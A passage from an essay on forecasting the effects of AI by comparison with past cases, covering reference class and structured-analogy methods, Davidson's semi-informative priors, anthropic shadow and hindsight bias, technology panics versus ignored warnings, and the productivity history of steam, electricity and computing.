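Small classes can also leave out the worst outcomes. According to the business case, none of seven comparable tram and light-rail schemes had overrun by more than 25 per cent. In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's later class of 63 light-rail projects, 6 per cent overran by at least 143 per cent.

The method suits construction because planners have many finished projects, a common measure of failure and forecasts that keep erring in the same direction. For roads alone, Flyvbjerg had 172 projects. But most of his evidence in 2006 showed that ordinary forecasts were biased, not that planners had done better with his method. None of the several hundred forecasts he had reviewed was a reference class forecast. The direct support for the method came mainly from psychological experiments on simpler predictions. Flyvbjerg also accepted two limits that matter a great deal for AI.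 The right class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and past cases may not reveal the risk of an outcome more extreme than any of them.

### Structured analogies

When there are too few past cases to form a distribution, a forecaster can at least use analogies more systematically. Green and Armstrong (*Structured analogies for forecasting*, 2007) asked experts to list past cases that resembled a conflict, rate how similar each one was, and match each case's outcome to a possible outcome of the new conflict. An administrator then turned their answers into a forecast, so the experts couldn't list analogies and then ignore them.

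Green and Armstrong compared experts' unaided judgment with structured analogies for forecasting decisions in eight conflicts. Unaided judgment was right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time, and working together didn't make experts more accurate. The figure rose to 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

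The improvement from 32 to 46 per cent is encouraging, although eight conflicts are a small sample. The 60 per cent figure is harder to interpret, because experts who know several relevant cases first-hand might forecast better by any method. Experts' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* summarises a related study of unaided judgment, in which high-confidence forecasts were right 28 per cent of the time and low-confidence ones 41 per cent.

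A later study by Green and Armstrong suggests that a structured method doesn't prevent a bad choice of class. They applied their method to climate change, but defined the target as "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". The definition alone is worrying, because someone searching for past alarms will easily think of false ones, while someone searching for past cases of industrial pollution changing the atmosphere will think of the ozone hole. Similarly, defining the target as "panic about AI" brings to mind very different cases from defining it as "the arrival of machines that can do most human work".

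### Mixing several classes

A forecaster who can't settle on one class can use several. If each class *i* has base rate *b* and weight *w*, and the weights add up to one, the combined probability is:

P = Σ wᵢbᵢ

Each weight has to be the probability that its class is the right guide, not a score for how closely AI resembles that class. Rating AI seven out of ten for resemblance to electricity doesn't make it 70 per cent likely that electricity's base rate applies.

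The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the people affected lost either most of their population or control of their own government within a century after 1 per cent of general-purpose technologies, 5 per cent of weapons of mass destruction, and 60 per cent of cases in which a more capable group encroached on a less capable one. Three forecasters accept these base rates but weight the three classes of cases differently.

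| How the forecaster sees AI | General-purpose technologies (1%) | Weapons of mass destruction (5%) | More capable group (60%) | Combined probability | After a likelihood ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly a technology | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 4% | 8% |
| Undecided | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 20% | 33% |
| Mostly a rival | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 43% | 60% |

The answers differ about tenfold, although all three people agree about the history. For the undecided forecaster, the class of more capable groups contributes 18 of the 20 percentage points. Doubling the base rate for general-purpose technologies would add less than half a point, whereas moving a tenth of the total weight from that class to more capable groups would add about six. More research on steam engines would therefore do little to resolve the three people's disagreement, which is about whether AI will act as a group with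 aims of its own.

The last column adjusts for a feature that sets AI apart from most members of the classes. The rule is:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common the feature was among cases that had the outcome, divided by how common it was among cases that didn't. Suppose people could copy the thing cheaply in half of the cases that ended badly and a quarter of the others. The ratio is then 2. Multiplying the undecided forecaster's odds of 1 to 4 (20 per cent) by 2 gives odds of 1 to 2, or about 33 per cent.

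A forecaster who gave extra weight to the class of more capable groups because AI can copy itself has already counted copying, so multiplying by 2 as well would count it twice. If no past case had the feature, forecasters can't get the ratio by counting cases, so it is a guess even if it looks exact.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

Kahneman called forecasting from a class of similar cases the outside view, and forecasting from the details of the case at hand the inside view. The economist Robin Hanson took an outside view of AI in "Economics of the Singularity" (2008). He treated the beginnings of farming and industry as two earlier jumps in the world economy's growth rate. He argued that if a third jump were of similar size, an economy that doubled about every 15 years would soon double every week to every month. That year he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought one AI project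 might improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. Hanson replied partly that the gains from earlier jumps had not stayed with one small group.

Yudkowsky set out his objection in a 2010 post, "'Outside View!' as Conversation-Halter". A student's past essays are a good guide to when the student will finish the next one, because the next essay resembles the old ones about as closely as the old ones resemble each other. Advanced AI doesn't resemble the industrial revolution that closely. One person can class AI with past economic revolutions, another with the emergence of human intelligence, and each can call the other's reasoning biased. People now call this "reference class tennis".

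In the 2008 debate, Hanson answered that new theories are easy to invent and hard to check, so people should put more trust in theories that have worked on cases they know well. This is a serious reply, since the Edinburgh planners also had a detailed story about why their project was different. But two jumps in growth are a far weaker basis for a forecast than 172 roads. Yudkowsky seems right that successes like Flyvbjerg's don't lend support to Hanson's argument, though Hanson also seems right that rejecting his reference class does nothing to support Yudkowsky's own theory of how AI will develop.

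In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, proposed dropping the term. He had once urged people to use the outside view more, but he came to think they had stretched the phrase from reference class forecasting to cover analogy, extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and distrusting anything that sounds weird. He recommended naming the specific method instead. His essay opens with someone's claim that people must rely on outside-view considerations to understand AI "takeoff" because nobody has seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to study.

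Some readers replied that the loose term "outside view" is still useful because it reminds them to ask how similar things went before. They can keep asking that and also name the method they are using. Naming it helps because each method needs different evidence, which a speaker can avoid giving by just saying "outside view". Extending a trend requires a series of measurements, and deferring to experts requires some reason to think they have been right before.

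### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most detailed attempt to use loose classes like these in a forecast. Tom Davidson set out to estimate the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort had gone into it and that AGI had not arrived.

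A simple answer comes from Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by assuming that every possible chance is equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). After 64 failed years, the chance of AGI is 1/66 in the next year and about 20 per cent by 2036. Davidson rejected the rule because it also implies a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year.

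He replaced that 50 per cent with a first-trial probability of 1/X. With his preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate, the chance after *n* failures is 1/(X + n). He used reference classes to choose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for 1/X, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build and developments that transformed work and society. A value of 1/300 gives a 4 per cent chance by 2036.

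Davidson also defined trials by growth in research effort, which gave 8 per cent, and by growth in the computing power used to develop AI, which gave 15 per cent. He put 30 per cent of the initial weight on each of the three approaches and 10 per cent on AGI being impossible. The mixing formula gives about 8 per cent. His full calculation, which shifts weight towards the approaches under which the failures to date are less surprising, gave the same figure. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1 to 18 per cent.

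A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the framework by the research group Epoch AI, objected that the whole approach was useless because AI research had no clear "first trial". Davidson had already answered part of this in his report, where he argues that the trials needn't be real because they are only a way to spread one's belief over how much total effort AGI might take. That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but X matters more than any other input, and Davidson himself says that choosing it is highly subjective and needs much more empirical work.

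Davidson's forecast of an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 can't be judged yet, and by October 2026 nobody had shown that a system met his definition. But the forecast has become a poor guide to what to expect now. The calendar-year version lowers the annual chance from 1/364 to 1/370 after six more years without AGI, and it takes no account of what language models learned to do in those years. People who did take such progress into account came to expect advanced AI sooner. In the research group AI Impacts' 2022 survey, AI researchers gave an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In its 2023 survey, that date was 2047. Davidson offered his number as a starting point for people to update with other evidence, and quoting it as a finished forecast leaves out that step.

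### A procedure for choosing and reporting classes

Suppose someone wants to know whether an independent accident investigator would make AI safer, and doesn't want to rely on aviation alone.

1. Define the outcome so that people who disagree could check it in every case. "Serious accidents per unit of use fell by a fifth within ten years" is clear enough, but "the industry became safer" is not.
2. Write the rule for membership before looking up the results. "Independent accident investigators that a government set up" covers Britain's marine and rail investigation branches, the US Chemical Safety Board and England's health-care investigator, as well as the NTSB. Include bodies that closed or achieved little, which are harder to find because records favour survivors.
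3. Ask someone who expects the opposite answer to propose another class. A sceptic might suggest every new safety agency in a fast-changing industry.
4. Report the number of cases and the base rate for each class separately. With only three or four cases, compare them closely and leave out the percentage.
5. When combining classes, publish the weights and recalculate the answer with the sceptic's weights. If the conclusion changes, say so next to the main figure.
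6. Adjust for AI's distinctive features last, count each one once, and say which ratios are guesses. Then name a finding that would change the weights, such as evidence that AI developers' logs seldom reveal why a system failed.

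## How the record of past technologies misleads

Counting past cases helps only if the cases people can find are a fair sample of what happened, and often they aren't. Some events left no record, and people have forgotten many others. Of the rest, researchers tend to study the dramatic ones, and they already know how each one ended.

### Lost records and the anthropic shadow

In September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym, and the authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989. Someone who counted nuclear accidents from official sources in 1970 would have missed one of the worst. Public counts of AI incidents may have similar gaps, because developers hold most of the evidence.

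A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. In a 2010 paper on asteroid impacts and other natural disasters, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the evidence the "anthropic shadow". Suppose a catastrophe has probability P of happening and, if it happens, probability Q of leaving no survivors. Among the worlds where somebody is left to look back, the share with a catastrophe in their past is:

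P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

Imagine 100 planets like Earth, where the chance of a catastrophe (P) is 0.5 and the chance that it leaves no survivors (Q) is 0.9. The catastrophe strikes 50 planets and leaves survivors on five of them. Historians therefore exist on 55 planets, the 50 that were spared and the five with survivors. Only five of the 55, or 9 per cent, have a catastrophe in their records, so most of the historians would conclude that the risk was low, although it was 50 per cent.

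People often treat the decades without nuclear war as evidence that the risk was small. By 2026, 77 years had passed since the Soviet Union's first nuclear test. If the risk of war was 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of 77 years without one was 93 per cent. If the risk was 2 per cent a year, the chance was 21 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower risk by about 4.4 to 1. This ratio doesn't allow for the anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because people can only look back on a history that left survivors. The correction is to divide each chance by the probability, at that level of risk, that anyone would have survived. If a nuclear war had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the ratio falls only to 4.1. At 90 per cent it falls to 1.4, and if war would certainly have killed everyone, the record doesn't favour either level of risk.

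One objection is that even a very large nuclear war would probably have left survivors, so the adjustment should be small. A more basic objection, from the philosopher Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), is that there is no bias to correct. Survival is more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one, so it is itself evidence of safety. Counting that evidence as well brings the ratio back to 4.4, whatever the value of Q. A well-known example from the philosopher John Leslie supports Thomas. A prisoner who survives a volley from a large firing squad could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Philosophers still dispute whether a person's own existence should count as evidence in this way.

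Even without any anthropic shadow, 77 years is a short record. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, there would be a 46 per cent chance of going 77 years without one. Near misses add evidence, because people survive to describe them. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. But governments keep some near misses secret, and nobody knows how close the known ones came to war.

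The same doubts apply to the remark that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, which would be true whenever anyone was around to make it. Even if Thomas is right that survival counts as evidence, it is evidence about the technologies people have already lived with, and much weaker evidence about a new one that could do harm in a different way.

### Forgotten failures and chosen cases

Survivorship bias also affects memory, because people mostly see the technologies that lasted. ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from an American technology-policy think tank, blames "generations of fear mongers" for alarm about books, bicycles, video games and email. People still use all four, but hardly anyone now mentions the X-ray machines that many shoe shops had from the 1920s to the 1950s, which showed customers the bones of their feet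 inside new shoes. Doctors warned about the radiation, and American states began banning the machines in 1957. A list of feared technologies compiled from memory will probably leave out many that deserved the fear. Memory can also exaggerate danger, since far more people have heard of Chernobyl than of any reactor that ran for decades without serious trouble.

Researchers add another bias, called selection on the outcome, when they choose cases by their results. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) used a popular theory about economic growth to demonstrate the problem. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew quickly while their governments kept workers under tight control. Many concluded that repressing workers helped an economy grow.

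Geddes rated labour repression from 1 to 4 in these countries and in most other developing ones, leaving out Communist states, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars. She compared the ratings with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Repression statistically accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth among East Asian countries but 7 per cent in the full sample, where more repressive countries, if anything, grew slightly more slowly. Choosing countries by region had much the same effect as choosing them by growth, because East Asian economies grew an average of 5.2 per cent a year and African ones 1.0 per cent. Geddes cautioned that such a simple comparison couldn't refute the theory, since other factors might be hiding a real effect.

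Geddes found a similar problem in Theda Skocpol's study of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, which attributed them partly to military threats from abroad. Skocpol had used contrasting cases to test other steps in her argument, but not this one. In Latin American countries that met the theory's other conditions, Geddes found eight defeats that cost a country territory or led to an invasion. Only one, Bolivia's in 1935, led to revolution within 20 years. A study of safety laws that followed disasters would have the same weakness if it left out the disasters that no law followed.

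A study's end date can also bias its conclusions. Albert Hirschman ended a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, when inflation had been at or below 10 per cent for two years, and suggested that Chileans would learn to control it. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that they had. Likewise, a history of nuclear power that stopped in 1978 would leave out the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

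Studies of selected cases still have uses. Geddes considered them ideal for working out in detail how something happens and for suggesting causes to test. They can also refute a claim that disasters always require some condition, since one disaster without it is a counterexample. But *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, says that researchers have reason to worry about this bias even if they don't want to generalise. If Singapore would have grown just as fast without repressing trade unions, the repression doesn't explain growth even in Singapore.

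### An example with 100 technologies

Suppose that people have introduced 100 technologies and that someone has a complete record of them. The numbers are invented.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody warned | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Nobody warned | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Two entirely accurate history books can lead readers to opposite conclusions. One historian writes about the 20 harmful technologies and finds that somebody had warned about 16 of them, so readers conclude that governments should listen to warnings. Readers of another historian's book, about the 24 false alarms, conclude that governments should ignore warnings.

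The full table supports neither conclusion. Of the 40 technologies that somebody warned about, 40 per cent were harmful, compared with about 7 per cent of the others. A warning is therefore a useful sign of danger, even though most warnings were wrong. Taking a precaution after every warning is worthwhile if it always works, costs the same each time, and costs less than 40 per cent of the average harm done by a harmful technology.

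Neither historian mentions the 56 harmless technologies that nobody warned about, because nothing happened that would make a good story. If there had been only six of them, both historians could have written the same accounts, but warnings would have been useless as a guide. Four of the ten technologies without a warning would then have been harmful, the same 40 per cent as among those with one.

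Real cases are harder to sort into such a table, because a precaution that works can make a real danger look like a false alarm. Before 2000, governments and companies spent heavily on repairing software that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong on 1 January. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the European Environment Agency considered this "millennium bug" a possible false alarm for future study. Countries that had prepared less, such as Italy, also had few failures, which suggests some of the work was unnecessary, although they may have benefited from software repaired elsewhere.

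### Judging decisions after the outcome

Even a fair sample of cases can mislead people who know how each one ended. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a short account of a real event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the event ended. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had occurred, which was false for three of the groups.

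Students who didn't know the result gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57 per cent. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave them a 38 per cent chance, compared with 21 per cent from those who didn't know the result. In all 24 such comparisons, learning an outcome made it seem more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Learning the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers learned caution after "sharp reverses" than those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

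Asking people to disregard the outcome barely helped. In the second experiment, 80 students were asked to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failures. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment as part of a study with 890 participants and found a fairly large effect. The failures are a reason for caution about the size of hindsight bias, but researchers have found it in many other studies too.

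These results suggest that people will judge past regulators too harshly, both when a risk they accepted led to disaster and when a precaution they took turned out to be unnecessary. The swine flu decision of 1976 is a good test. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, describes the evidence officials had. One theory held that major flu epidemics came about every 11 years, another held that the most dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years, and experts believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. But British researchers had infected six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and an American study of monkeys suggested that the disease would be mild. A reader today knows that no pandemic came, and will naturally give more weight to the volunteer and monkey studies. Hansen and Tickner count the episode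 as a false alarm, but they don't think the decision was obviously wrong given the science of the time. The criticism that officials should have considered stockpiling the vaccine is fairer, because Russell Alexander had raised that option at the time.

Courts can have the same difficulty. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a former official of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed about 300 people. An appeal court later acquitted the scientists and reduced the official's sentence. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein et al., 2016) attributes the original verdict to hindsight bias. Hindsight may not be the whole explanation, because prosecutors objected mainly to reassurances residents had received, and a court can judge those without expecting anyone to predict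 an earthquake.

Ignoring outcomes altogether would also be a mistake. An accident is evidence that the risk was higher than people thought, and regulators should use it when they estimate the next risk. It is much weaker evidence that the earlier decision was careless. Fischhoff points out that nobody could disprove an estimate of zero, 7 per cent or 98.6 per cent for the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s. Because no such war occurred, the only estimate we can rule out is 100 per cent.

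### Technology panics and ignored warnings

The history of technology includes many panics and many ignored warnings, so people can cite it whether they think the alarm about AI is exaggerated or justified.

The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, traces public worry about novels, radio, comics, television, video games and social media. In 1941, the paediatrician Mary Preston claimed that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben divides the cycle into four stages. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start again from basic questions because they have no shared theory to build on. Before they finish, public worry shifts to a newer technology and the cycle restarts.

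Orben gives no rule for choosing these examples. They are mostly media that children used, so they offer little guidance on chemicals, weapons or AI agents. Her account doesn't show that the fears were false. She argues that panics usually end because something newer comes along, not because evidence reassures people. She mainly complains that research is too slow and repetitive to guide policy, and she expects that someone will eventually invent a harmful technology. ITIF presents her work as an answer to "fear mongers", which goes further than her argument.

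By contrast, most of the historical cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) are harms that governments failed to prevent despite early warnings, including harms from lead in petrol, second-hand smoke and the mercury that poisoned people at Minamata in Japan. An editorial team chose the topics with advice from scientists and others. *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the agency's earlier volume from 2001, says that the editors asked authors when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do. Those questions can help explain how governments come to ignore sound warnings. But the cases can't show how often warnings are sound, because most of the warnings in them turned out to be right.

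According to edie, the agency also asked contributors to the 2001 volume to judge decisions in the "spirit of the times". The instruction was sensible, but Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that it may have little effect.

The agency recognised that false alarms were missing. For the 2001 volume it invited industry representatives to suggest precautions that had proved unnecessary, but found none of the examples suitable. For the 2013 report, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged cases of over-regulation, most of them from a few sources, and checked each against scientific reviews. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. Most of the others were alarms that led to no regulation, hazards with other risks besides the disputed one, or cases where reducing one risk would have increased another. Only four met their definition of a false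 alarm:

- the swine flu vaccination programme of 1976
- a 1977 American decision to require warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation
- a 1971 American decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned

The definition was strict because it required both regulatory action and at least "high confidence" in later evidence that the suspected risk was not real. The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism didn't count, even though it led British parents to refuse vaccination, because no government had restricted the vaccine. An opinion piece published by Cambridge Network objected to the definition and called the confidence threshold the researchers' subjective judgment. The criticism is largely fair, because a count that excludes alarms regulators didn't act on can't show how often alarms are false.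 The count also depends on when someone makes it. Hansen and Tickner classed the effect of mobile phones on health as unsettled, but a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that phones probably don't cause brain cancer.

Only four of the 88 cases were clear false alarms, but that doesn't show that precaution is "nearly always beneficial", as a summary on PreventionWeb, a United Nations site about disaster risk, says. The 88 were all alleged false alarms, not a sample of all precautions, and unsettled cases can't be counted as successes. Hansen and Tickner's own conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings is also weakly supported, because nobody counted both in the same sample. Their work does show that lists of regulatory overreaction are unreliable, since roughly 30 of the supposed false alarms were real risks.

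### Checking a list of precedents

Readers who see a list of precedents in an argument about AI should first ask how the cases were chosen. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* states its rule for the 43 works it covers. Each must draw on the nuclear domain to offer insights for AI, engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, and make a recommendation. This is a reasonable way to study how researchers use the comparison, but a poor way to find out whether most experts consider it useful, since those who don't have less reason to write about it. When a list has no stated rule, it is safer to treat it as a set of examples than to calculate a percentage from it.

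A list of ignored warnings is also misleading without the warnings that governments heeded and those that were wrong, and a list of panics is misleading without the feared technologies that people abandoned. Prevented harms are the hardest cases to find. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better safety data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. If no other country had sold it, her refusal might now look like needless delay.

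Last, anyone drawing lessons from past decisions should judge each one by what people knew when they made it, using documents from before the outcome because memories are less reliable. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When later asked to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. A regulator who approves or restricts an AI system could avoid this problem by writing down the estimated risk, and the reasons for it, on the day of the decision.

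## AI as a general-purpose technology beside steam, electricity and computing

General-purpose technologies are the best documented of the classes people put AI in. Officials in nineteenth-century Britain counted the steam engines in factories, American census takers asked manufacturers what powered their machines, and economists have argued about computers and productivity since the 1980s. People usually conclude from this history that AI will change the economy a great deal, but slowly, because firms take decades to reorganise around a new technology.

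### Does AI belong in the class?

In a 1995 paper, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology as one that spreads to most sectors, keeps improving, and makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it. They called the third property innovational complementarity. Electric motors saved energy, but they had this property because they also let engineers design better factories.

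AI clearly meets the second criterion, since models have become more capable every year. It only partly meets the first. People in nearly every industry use AI, but most American firms told the Census Bureau in 2026 that they didn't use it. That doesn't rule AI out, because steam also spread unevenly. In 1870, a century after James Watt patented his engine, mining and cotton textiles still had almost half of Britain's steam power. On the third criterion, AI has given biologists predicted structures for most known proteins and has changed how programmers work, but nobody has a good measure of its effect on research across the economy. An essay published by the IMF (2025) calls it "likely" that AI qualifies, which seems about right.

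The label "general-purpose technology" does not indicate how large a technology's effects will be or when they will come. Economists also tend to apply it after a technology has succeeded, which is selection on the outcome. Nuclear power was a plausible candidate in the 1950s, but hardly anyone lists it now. The record of steam, electricity and computing can therefore show what happened when a technology did transform the economy, but not how often a promising one does. The category is also loosely defined. David and Wright (1999) note in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that published lists had grown to include lasers and the factory system, and worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand".

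### Steam, where the engine itself was the problem

Watt patented his engine in 1769, but steam did little for British productivity for the next sixty years. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added each year to growth in output per worker, counting both factory engines and railways.

| Period | Steam's contribution (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
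| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Railways account for about two-thirds of the peak. The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as industries growing more productive by clustering together, but Crafts thinks those would also have come mostly after 1850.

The main reason for the delay was that early engines burned too much coal. Water wheels remained cheaper for many jobs, and steam only caught up with water as a source of power in 1830. One steam horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Better boilers then made high-pressure engines practical, and the cost fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

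### Electricity, where factories had to be rebuilt

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for productivity.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, they mostly used each one to turn a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. This "group drive" left the factory much as it was. The large gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Factories no longer had to support shafts, so owners could build them lighter and on a single storey, arrange machines in the order materials passed through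 them, and alter one department without stopping the rest.

Electric motors took about forty years to become the main source of mechanical power in American manufacturing. Thomas Edison's central power stations date from the early 1880s, but by the end of that decade electric motors supplied less than half of one per cent of that power. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, puts the share at roughly 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904. It passed half around 1919 and was close to 80 per cent by 1929.

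Productivity followed the same timetable. In American manufacturing, total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already surged in the previous decade. A pattern this broad suggests a common cause rather than a run of separate inventions.

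Factory owners had sensible reasons to delay switching to electricity. Their old factories still worked, and a modest saving on power didn't justify scrapping them. The real price of electricity also fell slowly at first, by only 1.3 per cent a year between 1892 and 1902, compared with 10 per cent a year between 1912 and 1920.

Electricity was probably not the only cause of the surge, though. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Expensive labour gave owners another reason to reorganise. David and Wright attribute the 1920s boom to the combination of electrification and higher wages, so a forecast that AI will repeat it should identify what would push firms to reorganise as the wage rise did.

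The surge also came late for a purely arithmetical reason. Let *s* be the share of factories that have adopted a technology and θ the fraction of costs it saves them. Average cost in the industry is then 1 − θs, and the rate at which it falls is:

θ × (ds/dt) / (1 − θs)

Adoption of a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest when half the factories have adopted it. The fastest percentage fall in average costs comes a little later, because each further saving is measured against a lower cost level. If the technology halves costs, this happens at 59 per cent adoption. We should therefore expect weak productivity growth while adoption is low, whether or not the technology will eventually matter a great deal.

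David found that the use of motors to drive individual machines grew by 26.2 per cent a year relative to all factory power between 1899 and 1914, and that the computer's share of the services of business equipment grew by 26.4 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997. He warned that the match was more likely than not a coincidence, and that the history of electricity did not guarantee a surge from computers.

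### How long is the lag?

Crafts estimates that steam took about 80 years to have its main effect on growth, and electricity about 40. Computing seems to have been faster. It added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever did in Britain, and about 1.8 points a year between 1996 and 2001. Crafts thought the real puzzle was why people had expected so much so soon. But the boom ended in the mid-2000s, so it was much shorter than the growth that followed electrification.

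Extending the series to predict AI's lag, for example at ten or fifteen years, gives a result that depends on the start dates chosen. The computer boom came about 25 years after the first microprocessor and about 45 years after the first commercial computers. AI research began in 1956, the methods behind today's systems became dominant after 2012, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A forty-year lag would have ended in 1996 if counted from 1956, and would end in 2062 if counted from 2022.

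The cause of a past technology's lag is a better guide to AI than the lag's length. The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, which summarises Crafts's later work, attributes the lag to the time needed for the technology to improve, for equipment prices to fall and for firms to reorganise. The first two caused most of steam's delay, and rapid progress in AI should shorten delays of that kind. Reorganisation caused most of electricity's delay in its later years, when a better motor would have done little to help a factory built around a shaft. Much of the disagreement about AI's economic effects is about which of these delays will matter most.

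### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising also distorts productivity statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that a general-purpose technology needs large investments in new processes, products, business models and skills, and that national accounts don't record most of these as investment. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later, when the investments pay off.

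Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, and output drops to 90. Measured productivity has fallen by 10 per cent, although the ten have been developing a better process. A year later they return to production, and under the new process the firm makes 115 units. Measured productivity jumps by 28 per cent, though the firm is only 15 per cent more productive than when it started. On a graph, the dip and the rise look roughly like a J.

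Adjusting for investments related to computer hardware and software puts American productivity at the end of 2017 15.9 per cent above the official level. In the 2018 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at AI and found "small but growing" effects.

The J-curve is a good reason not to treat a productivity slump as proof that a technology has failed, but it gives little reason to expect a boom, since a firm that wastes its money on AI goes through the same dip. Estimates of the hidden investments are based partly on stock-market values, assuming that investors pay for assets the accounts leave out. That is reasonable in normal times, but a bubble in AI shares would also raise those values and could be mistaken for hidden investment.

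### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew a general forecast from this history in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that people will stay in control of AI and that its effects will arrive gradually, over decades. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

They separate stages that reports on AI progress often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as a better language model. Innovation turns those methods into useful products. Adoption and diffusion bring the products into daily use, while people and organisations adapt to them. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and the last is the slowest because it depends on how fast people, firms and laws change. A new model can therefore score far higher on a test without changing how any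 hospital works.

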